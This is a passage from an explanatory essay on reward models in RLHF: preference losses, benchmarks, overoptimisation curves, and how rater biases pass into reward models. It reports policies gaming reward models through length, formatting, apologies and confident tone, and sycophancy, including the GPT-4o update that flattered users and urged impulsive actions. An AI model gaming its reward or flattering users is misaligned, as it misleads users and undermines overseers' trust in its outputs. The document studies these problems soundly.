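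$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any difference in score into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. For a pair in which the rater chose $y_w$ and rejected $y_l$, training reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

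Suppose a reward model gives two versions of a cover letter scores of 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts that a rater will prefer the first version 69% of the time. If the rater does, the loss is about 0.37. If the rater prefers the second version, the loss is about 1.17, and the update pushes the scores in the opposite direction, more than twice as hard. A choice that the model already predicts with 99% confidence hardly changes the model.

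The loss doesn't include the rater's reasons, so the network has to learn which features of the text predict choices across many pairs. These features may include length or a confident tone as well as accuracy.

Only differences in score matter. If the two letters scored 101.2 and 100.4, the prediction and the loss would be the same. Adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt wouldn't change them either, because raters only compare answers to the same prompt. So a score of 3 for a letter and 1 for advice about a rash is no evidence that the letter is better. The InstructGPT team shifted the scores so that answers written by its contractors averaged zero. GRPO makes this unnecessary because it subtracts each group's average score. It also divides by the spread of the group's scores, so three answers that score 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 get the same advantages as three that score 1,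 2 and 3, even though raters could barely tell the first three apart.

A single score also puts all answers to a prompt in one order. If 69% of raters prefer A to B and 69% prefer B to C, the model has to predict that 83% will prefer A to C. It can't represent a group with those two majorities in which most raters also prefer C to A.

When people want different things, the difference between the fitted scores depends on the size of the majority, and training then increases the majority's share. If raters split 60 to 40 in favour of light corrections over a rewrite, like the users in the earlier cover letter example, the fitted scores differ by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. If the starting model does each equally often, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective with a KL penalty of $\beta=0.1$ makes light corrections 98% of the time.

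### How far raters agree

InstructGPT's training raters agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, and a second group, whose judgements the team did not use for training, agreed on 77.3%. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the disagreement doesn't seem to come from careless contractors.

Disagreement between raters limits how often a reward model can match one rater's choice, but the limit isn't necessarily the 73% agreement rate. If each rater independently picks the more popular answer with probability $q$ on every pair, two raters agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, which is 0.73 when $q$ is about 0.84. A perfect model would always pick the more popular answer and match 84% of choices. If raters instead agree completely on 46% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, no model could do better than 73%. The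 limit for real raters should be between 73% and 84%.

### Better pairs, same formula

Much of the progress in reward models has come from the comparison data rather than the loss. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs, mostly from public collections, and kept 26 million. They trained eight scalar reward models (models that output one number) on these pairs, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using only the Bradley–Terry loss.

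People first labelled a small set of pairs under a strict protocol. They had to check facts with a search engine, and they used a language model to run any code. Language models then labelled more pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. After each of eight rounds, the team looked for human-labelled pairs that the current reward model got wrong and collected more like them. This produced about a million pairs. Reward models and language models filtered the remaining millions without human help.

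In an experiment on the first round, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering them with people raised it by 2.3. Human filtering helped more when raters had more information and tools. In a second experiment, the score rose from 71.0 to 71.4 when raters saw only the conversation and the two answers, to 72.1 when they also had notes on the task and on what a good answer needed, and to 74.2 when they followed the full protocol, with search engines and other tools. Differences between the three groups of pairs could account for up to 0.6 points, so the smallest gain may not be real.

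A rater of medical advice who can't look up a drug dose has little choice but to pick the reply that reads better. However, the poor result for language models working alone may be out of date, because the team used models from 2025 or earlier.

### Reward models that write before they decide

A scalar model reads an answer and outputs a score in one pass, without reasoning through it first. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that such models therefore tend to learn surface features that correlate with raters' choices. RM-Bench, a test that varies style separately from content, gives this some support. On its hard pairs, where the better answer is the plainer one, an earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters chose correctly only 42.1% of the time, which is worse than chance. But one of the eight new models, with 8 billion parameters, reached 86.5%.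 Both are scalar models, so much of the earlier model's weakness must have come from something else, most likely its training data.

Generative reward models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. The simplest kind is a judge, a general language model given instructions but no further training. Other kinds are trained to compare answers. StepFun, for example, fine-tuned its own instruction-tuned model on prompts for comparing answers. It then used reinforcement learning on pairs with known preferences, with a loss much like the Bradley–Terry one. A model can reach the right verdict through bad reasoning, so StepFun added a second model, MetaRM, that reduces the reward when it finds such reasoning. In tests over 200 training steps, adding MetaRM improved results by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark.

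Generative models are slower because they write text for every verdict. Comparing eight answers with one another takes 28 comparisons per prompt. StepFun instead compares each answer with one fixed reference answer, which takes eight. Its model outputs a confidence that the new answer wins, and the system converts this into a Bradley–Terry win rate and uses it as the reward. Unlike with the references that Su and colleagues used, an answer gets a higher reward for beating the reference than for matching it. The gain shrinks as the win rate approaches 100%, so a reference that the policy nearly always beats provides little training signal.

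*RRC* (2026) also builds its rewards from a generative model's rankings rather than its direct scores, and reports more accurate and reliable reward signals on six benchmarks. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines scalar and generative models to save computation.

### Testing a reward model

Researchers usually test a reward model by having it score several answers to a prompt and counting how often the best one scores highest. *RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts. Most come with one good answer and three bad ones, so random guessing picks the good one 25% of the time. Its six parts include factual accuracy, mathematics and precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Another part, called Ties, has questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, with only small differences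 among the right answers.

The table shows some of the results that Malik and colleagues published for models available in 2025.

| Model | Kind | Factual accuracy | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Ties | Average of all six parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | Scalar | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit, 72B | Generative | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 90.1 | 82.1 |
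| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 83.7 | 76.5 |

The small scalar model had the highest average, but Gemini was far ahead in mathematics, where it helps to work through a problem before judging it. JudgeBench, which uses difficult questions from other tests, shows a similar split. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, at its highest setting, judged every coding pair correctly, while the scalar model got 78.6% right. On knowledge questions, the scalar model led 76.6% to 67.5%. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), which tests longer answers, also found that scalar models scored highest overall but generative models did better on reasoning.

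All four models did worst on precise instructions, the part that Malik and colleagues labeled by checking answers with programs. A developer could use the same programs to compute the reward.

The test is still hard for newer models. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), GPT-6 picked the right answer for 75 of 100 prompts from *RewardBench 2* (95% interval 66% to 83%). We can't use this result to rank GPT-6 against the models in the table, because the interval is wide and the sample had a different mix of prompts from the official test.

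A reward model can score higher on these tests than it does at predicting people's choices. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 96.4% on the original RewardBench, which uses pairs chosen to have a clear right answer, but 77.3% on a collection of real people's choices. The lower score is consistent with how often InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other, although different people made these choices.

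A higher benchmark score does not guarantee better training either. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF. *RewardBench 2* seems to be a better guide. Its scores track how well a reward model picks the best of several finished answers, and they are of some use in predicting the results of PPO training. But Malik and colleagues found that results could degrade significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different model families, so the top-ranked model may be a poor choice for a particular policy.

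### Which rewards developers use

DeepSeek used program checks for almost all of R1's reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Nature* version) gives two reasons for not using learned reward models on reasoning tasks. Policies learned to exploit the reward models in large training runs, and retraining those models to keep up would take a lot of computation and complicate the process.

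DeepSeek had no program that could check responses for helpfulness and safety. R1's final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps. The team added general prompts and preference-based rewards only for the last 400, because it had found that more steps with the preference reward could lead to reward hacking. By contrast, R1-Zero's training, in which programs checked the answers, lasted 10,400 steps.

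The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers compared by DeepSeek-V3, an earlier language model, rather than by people. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in shuffled order because judges can favour a position. The team averaged the four verdicts, kept only pairs with a clear difference, and made sure that chosen and rejected answers had similar lengths overall. The safety model learned from 106,000 prompts with answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe" instead of compared in pairs. The helpfulness model read only the final part of each response, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, while the safety model read the whole response.

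*DeepSeek-R1* reports that this final stage raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 62.1 to 87.6 and the Arena-Hard score from 75.6 to 92.3. An earlier stage of reinforcement learning, aimed at reasoning, had raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 50.1 to 55.8 but lowered the Arena-Hard score from 77.0 to 73.2. This fits Yin and colleagues' finding that training on checkable tasks improves conversation less than training with a reward model.

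The comparison is confounded because the final stage also included more program-checked training. A more serious problem is that DeepSeek-V3 judged the training pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format. The policy therefore trained on a reward modelled on the benchmark's judging method, and some of the 17-point gain may reflect this match rather than more helpful answers.

StepFun's 2026 system separates the two kinds of reward in a similar way. Programs check logic, code and whether an answer follows explicit instructions. A trained model checks answers to science and mathematics questions, and it gave results 2% better on average than a rule-based checker over 450 steps. The generative reward model scores answers to tasks that nobody can verify, with a penalty for length. Answers with invented citations, overconfident claims or mixed languages get no reward, however well they compare with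 the reference. StepFun evidently didn't trust the comparison alone to catch these faults.

### Combining a checker with a reward model

A developer can also score the same answer with both a rule-based checker and a reward model. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) began by measuring the errors of each on 750 answers to mathematics problems whose solutions are hard to check by rule. The best rule-based checker never accepted a wrong answer but rejected about a third of the right ones. A reward model for mathematics, with a low passing score, accepted 92% of the right answers and 46% of the wrong ones.

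Their method, HERO, uses the checker to sort the answers into two groups and the reward model to rank the answers within each group. If $s$ is an answer's learned score, rescaled so that the lowest in its group is 0 and the highest is 1, the reward is

$$\hat r=\begin{cases}-\alpha+2\alpha s & \text{if the checker rejects the answer}\\ (1-\beta)+2\beta s & \text{if the checker accepts it}\end{cases}$$

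Here $\beta$ sets the width of the range and is different from the KL penalty's $\beta$. With both settings at 0.05, rejected answers earn between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so a persuasive wrong answer that the checker rejects can't outscore an accepted one. If the checker rejects every answer in a group, ordinary GRPO learns nothing from that group, but HERO can still learn from how the answers rank. HERO also gives up to twice the usual weight to prompts on which the learned scores vary widely.

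Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, after initial fine-tuning, on 2,000 problems at a time. The table gives average accuracy on four tests that are easy to check by rule and two that need a language model to grade.

| Training problems | Reward | Easy-to-check tests | Hard-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| Easy to check | Reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 |
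| Easy to check | Checker | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| Easy to check | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Reward model | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Hard to check | Checker | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| Hard to check | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 |

HERO did best in both settings. Its advantage over the reward model was much smaller on the hard-to-check problems, where the checker often rejects every answer and most of the training signal comes from the reward model. Ranking the rejected answers helped more than ranking the accepted ones. This makes sense if some of the rejected answers were right or nearly right.

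The largest gain was less consistent on a second model, OctoThinker-8B. After training on easy-to-check problems, HERO still averaged higher than the checker on the two hard-to-check tests (32.6 against 30.3), but it scored lower on one of them. That test has only 250 problems, and each model answered each problem once.

Like G3PO, a similar method for medical exam questions, HERO needs a program that sorts answers correctly most of the time. No such program exists for letters of condolence, so a bad letter can rank above a good one if its learned score is higher.

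## What goes wrong when a model is trained hard against a reward model?

A reward model that overrates a few bad responses does little harm while the policy rarely writes them. But training makes high-scoring responses more common, including the bad ones that the reward model overrates.

### How a rare mistake becomes a common answer

An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has three possible answers to one prompt. Before training, the policy gives answers A and B 49% of the time each and answer C 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned score gives 60% weight to quality and 40% to an irrelevant feature. That feature has a value of 0.1 in A and B and 1 in C, so the three answers score 0.58, 0.40 and 0.64.

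The reward model looks sound before training. In a test on pairs of different answers from the untrained policy, 92% of the pairs would be A against B, and the reward model would rank all of those correctly. The table shows how the policy that maximises the RLHF objective changes as the KL penalty, $\beta$, gets smaller.

| KL penalty | A | B | C | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
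| Untrained | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 13% | 6% | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 0.02 | 55% | 0% | 45% | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 6% | 0% | 94% | 0.64 | 0.43 |

Gentle training helps because it mostly replaces B with A, but harder training replaces A with C. The average score rises in every row, so a developer who watches only the score would pick the worst policy.

A reward model is also more likely to be wrong about rare answers, because its training data contained few of them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited comparisons of the starting model's answers may not solve this. If the network can't match people's judgement everywhere, training fits it best to the answers in its data. Similarly, a straight line fitted to the left end of a curve can miss the right end badly,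 and adding more points on the left won't fix that. Pan and colleagues add that a small change of wording produces a sequence of tokens that probably wasn't in the reward model's training data, which may be one reason scores can vary substantially between near-identical answers.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Finding the point where quality starts to fall would take a great many human comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used up to 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the policy's answers with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the gold score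 rose at first and later fell.

They optimised the policy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score, without changing any weights. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

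The values of $a$ and $b$ differ between the two formulas and between reward models. Roughly, $a$ is how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ is how strongly the proxy's errors later reduce it.

Suppose $a=1$ and $b=0.2$ in the first formula. The gain peaks at 1.25 when $d=2.5$ and returns to zero at $d=5$. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the KL divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so the peak corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from 16 would already give a gain of 0.99, and choosing from 60,000 would still give 1.16. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion answers. With these values, best-of-$n$ sampling wastes a lot of computation before it loses much of the gain.

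Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further, because each update starts from the result of the last. In the second formula, the gain peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. With $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, for example, it peaks at a $d$ of about 4.5 and falls to zero at about 12.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $b$, so quality fell more slowly. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

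Random error alone could not produce the fall in quality. If the proxy score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, an answer scoring 4 points above average would on average be 2 points better. Quality would rise more slowly than the score, but it would still rise. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers outside the range of the training data. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, so the reward model keeps scoring longer answers higher even when the extra length no longer helps.

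The experiment can't show how well the gold model matched what people want. If raters made systematic mistakes, the gold model would reproduce them, and real quality could start to fall earlier than the curves suggest.

### What later work has added

The same pattern appears in direct preference optimisation (DPO), where developers train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted this kind of training, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the pattern is consistent across methods and model sizes, and the decline can begin before the first pass through the comparisons is complete.

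Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average gain in quality can be at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

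where $K$ is the KL divergence that training may use, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all answers that would be relevant to a given prompt. The square root of a logarithm comes from the fact that the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. With $p=0.01$, increasing the data from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit from about $3.3\sigma$ to $4.5\sigma$. Moving the policy further than the data can support brings no benefit in this model and, with a real reward model, risks overoptimisation.

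They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The best gold score closely followed the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which grew from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. The trend held when noise reversed about a third of the labels.

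Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted finished answers rather than training a policy, and they used no human preferences. If their result carries over to policy training with human preferences, collecting more comparisons is an expensive way to delay overoptimisation. Carefully checked pairs, like those behind *Skywork-Reward-V2*, look like a better use of the money.

### Length, formatting and apologies

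The reward model errors that policies learn to exploit are often mundane. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments their optimised policies wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred a short one. Reward models can easily learn to favour length because informative answers tend to be longer, but a policy can add length without adding information. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) also lists formatting quirks among the surface features that preference reward models overfit to. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

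A confident tone probably belongs on this list too. StepFun withholds all reward from answers with overconfident claims, which suggests that the company did not expect its reward model to give them low scores reliably. This evidence is indirect and weaker than the evidence on length.

Correcting for one bias doesn't necessarily reduce the others. In the 2024 experiments on DPO, a length correction changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not reduce overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on length, which is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models are harder to exploit.

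### Judges that prefer machine prose

General language models used as judges can be biased towards text written by language models. In September 2026, Meta AI researchers removed a section, such as the abstract or introduction, from published computer-science papers and had a model write a replacement. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), the judges preferred the replacement to the expert's original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on whether Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 wrote the section and which of them judged it.

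The judges saw each pair in both orders, and the replacements had to be within about 15% of the original's length, so position and length can't account for much of the bias. Giving the judge a rubric made it worse. When GPT-5.6 wrote the criteria, the machine-written section scored higher every time. Meta found that its early rubrics rewarded breadth and fluent prose and penalised experts for things they had left out on purpose. Some of the replacements may have been better, but it is hard to believe that all of them were.

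Meta's proposed fix is to revise the instructions for writing rubrics until the experts' sections score higher than the machine's, then train a model against the new rubrics. Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced that they had solved the problem of AI slop. On five held-out papers, the machine's sections initially scored an average of 4.2 points higher than the experts'. After seven rounds of revision, the experts' sections scored an average of 2.76 points higher. A 27-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting rubrics scored 9.60 on the least favourable of three rubrics, on a scale where human writing scores 10.

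Only 38 human judgements support that claim. In 18 of them, the researchers rated sections of their own papers and preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times. In the other 20, readers preferred the trained model's stories 19 times. These results are lopsided enough to show that training improved the model, but none compared its writing with a person's, so they can't show that the new rubrics are right about when a person has written the better text. On Wikipedia articles, the same method raised the model's score only from 2.7 to 4.0 out of 10.

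### Limiting how far the policy moves

The KL penalty is the standard protection against these errors. In the three-answer example, it worked when $\beta$ was 0.1 but not when $\beta$ was 0.02, and the learned score did not show which setting was safe.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty was no better than stopping early. It made the gold score level off sooner, but at any given KL divergence the gold score was the same with or without it. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

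*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) makes a stronger case for the KL penalty by comparing it with an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its answers varied. Unlike the penalty, the bonus doesn't pull a drifting policy back towards the starting model. Training with the penalty stayed stable for a model with 6.9 billion parameters. With the bonus, a 2.8-billion-parameter model severely overoptimised at KL divergences similar to those that a smaller and a larger model had reached without immediate collapse. Developers therefore can't assume that a KL divergence that is safe for one model will be safe for another.

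The other option is to stop training before quality falls. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the reward model "just a vibe check" and said that developers can't run RLHF for long before the policy learns to game it (quoted on Willison's blog). DeepSeek, for example, limited training with preference rewards to 400 steps.

Deciding when to stop training requires a measure other than the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends human judgements that were not used in training, along with safety tests and adversarial prompts. The judgements can be expensive, because a developer would need about 1,500 comparisons at each of two points in training to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a policy's win rate from 60% to 55%. A stronger judge model is cheaper, but if it shares the reward model's bias toward long answers, its scores won't show the decline.

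### Making the reward model harder to exploit

A developer can train several reward models and combine their scores, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes. If three models score an answer at 3, 3 and 0, their average is 2. A more cautious choice is the lowest score, 0, so that an answer gets a high reward only when every model rates it highly. Combining scores helps when the models make different mistakes. If all three learned from similar comparisons that longer answers are better, they will all overrate the same padded answer. Ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", as the title of a later paper by Eisenstein and colleagues puts it.

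Collecting comparisons of the policy's latest answers addresses the shift in the data more directly. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, should raise the final gold score by $b\,d\log k$. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so each extra round helps less than the one before.

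Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the cycle of collecting comparisons, training a reward model and optimising the policy for four rounds, with a gold model in place of people. Overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round, but for most methods the gains were small after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked much better than the alternatives. The policy had only 410 million parameters, so the number of useful rounds could be quite different for a current model.

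Ackermann and colleagues avoid the cost of new comparisons by giving old ones different weights. When they retrain the reward model, a comparison between $y_w$ and $y_l$ counts in proportion to

$$\frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_1$ is the policy that wrote the answers and $\pi_i$ is the current one. If both answers have become three times as likely, the pair counts nine times as much. This improved the final policy on summarisation and chatbot tasks compared with standard RLHF. It can't supply information that the old data lack, though. In the three-answer example, C would appear in only about 4% of the original pairs, and once the policy favoured C, those few pairs would carry most of the weight.

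*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* also updates the reward model during training. It gives the reward model the policy's hidden states (its internal activations as it processes an answer), which change as the policy changes. This is meant to stop the policy from exploiting a fixed pattern such as the apologies.

### Telling the best answers apart

Not all of a reward model's mistakes matter equally. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, a paper accepted for the ICLR conference in 2026, argue that overoptimisation comes mainly from mistakes about the best answers. They measure an answer's true quality by its rank among the starting model's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and suppose that the reward model puts these ranks in a different order. If $q(s)$ is the true quality of an answer with score $s$, the ideal policy's average quality is

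$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(s)\,e^{s/\beta}\,ds}{\int_0^1 e^{s/\beta}\,ds}$$

When $\beta=0.1$, the exponential gives an answer scoring 1 about 148 times the weight of one scoring 0.5. The table applies the formula to a perfect reward model and two faulty ones, one that reverses the ranking of the worse half of the answers and one that reverses the ranking of the better half. The KL divergence is the same across each row.

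| KL penalty | Perfect | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

All three reward models give similar results with gentle training. With hard training, reversing the worse half makes almost no difference, but reversing the better half removes nearly all the gain over the untrained average of 0.50.

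The theory assumes that equally good answers always get the same score, so it leaves out some of the best-documented errors, such as a bonus for length or apologies. Its practical lesson still seems right, because a policy trained hard produces mostly high-scoring answers, and the scoring errors that matter are the ones on those answers.

Models rarely write excellent answers at the start of training, so Zhang and colleagues took them from stronger models. GPT-4.1 compared two strong answers to the same prompt and added rubric criteria to distinguish them. In one example, two answers to a question about a girl with a dangerous blood clot behind the eye both scored 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 then added a requirement that the answer call for urgent imaging, which only one did.

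They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 5,000 medical prompts with different rewards. GPT-4.1 judged the win rate against Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

| Reward | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 10.8% | 0.172 |
| Preference reward model | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| First rubric | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Refined on one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Refined on one pair of excellent answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
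| Refined on four varied pairs of excellent answers | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The preference reward model learned from pairs of the starting model's own answers. Adding pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the HealthBench score at 0.303. Zhang and colleagues suspect the extra pairs trained the reward model to reward surface features that the judge rates highly.

In longer runs, policies trained on the first rubrics peaked early and then declined rapidly. Refining the rubrics on varied, excellent answers delayed the decline until late in training but did not prevent it. The refined rubrics were still poor at comparing pairs of strong answers, the task they were meant for. They matched GPT-4.1's preference on 47.9% of such pairs, up from 40.3% for the first rubrics, with ties counted as wrong.

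GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons behind the win rates, so some of the improvement may reflect its own preferences. The gain on HealthBench is better evidence because its criteria come from physicians. The researchers hand-picked the general prompts and left out creative writing and other open-ended requests, so the results on those prompts provide little evidence about tasks like the letter of condolence.

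## What errors does a reward model take over from the people who rate?

A reward model that predicted its raters' choices perfectly would avoid overoptimisation, which happens because the prediction is imperfect, but it would still reproduce every choice the raters got wrong. If people with a rash tend to prefer the reply that calls it harmless, such a model will score that reply highest even when the rash needs treatment. Collecting more comparisons from the same people makes the model better at predicting their choices but doesn't correct the error.

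### Raters who like agreement

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human comparisons. They had GPT-4 label how the responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response the raters chose. The raters also favoured truthful responses, and no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

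The same researchers tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because each agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers who couldn't look anything up also preferred the explained corrections overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

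Training can amplify a small rater bias. Suppose 55% of raters prefer an answer that endorses a user's false belief to one that corrects it. The fitted reward model then scores the endorsing answer about 0.2 higher. With a KL penalty coefficient of 0.1, a model that started out endorsing the belief in 20% of its answers would endorse it in 65% at the training optimum.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general condition. Let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer endorses the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Under gentle training, the share of endorsing answers changes by approximately

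$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(A(x,y),\,r(x,y)\big)$$

where $\beta$ is the KL penalty and the covariance is over the starting model's answers. Sycophancy therefore grows if endorsing answers score higher on average. Under harder training, a few endorsing answers with very high scores can be enough.

To see how often this happens, they took many factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and had a model write 64 answers endorsing the suggestion and 64 correcting it for each question. Public reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. So these reward models favoured correcting the user on most questions, which fits the mixed results that Sharma and colleagues got when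 they optimised against Claude 2's reward model.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of every answer that endorses a user's false belief, just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. In the example with 55% of raters, the penalty would be 0.2 and the model would stay at 20%. But a developer would need to reliably detect both false beliefs and answers that endorse them, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

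### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT users can give a reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was trained with these ratings as an additional reward. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies. The company believed that the changes in a model update had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the account can't show how much of the increase in sycophancy came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

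OpenAI's checks before the release relied partly on the same kind of approval. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI went with the users' reaction. Because the trial measured what users liked, it couldn't catch a fault they liked.

Sycophancy can also harm the people who like it. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's responses as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They were also less willing to repair the personal conflict they had discussed with it.

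Someone who rates a reply to their own question may share the mistake in the question, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophancy than those of independent raters. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), has some relevant data. They used a language model to judge whether the user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. The table shows how often the preferred response agreed more with the claim, minus how often it agreed less.

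| Collection and raters | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, users rating replies to their own prompts | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| HH-RLHF, crowdworkers judging as if the requests were theirs | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
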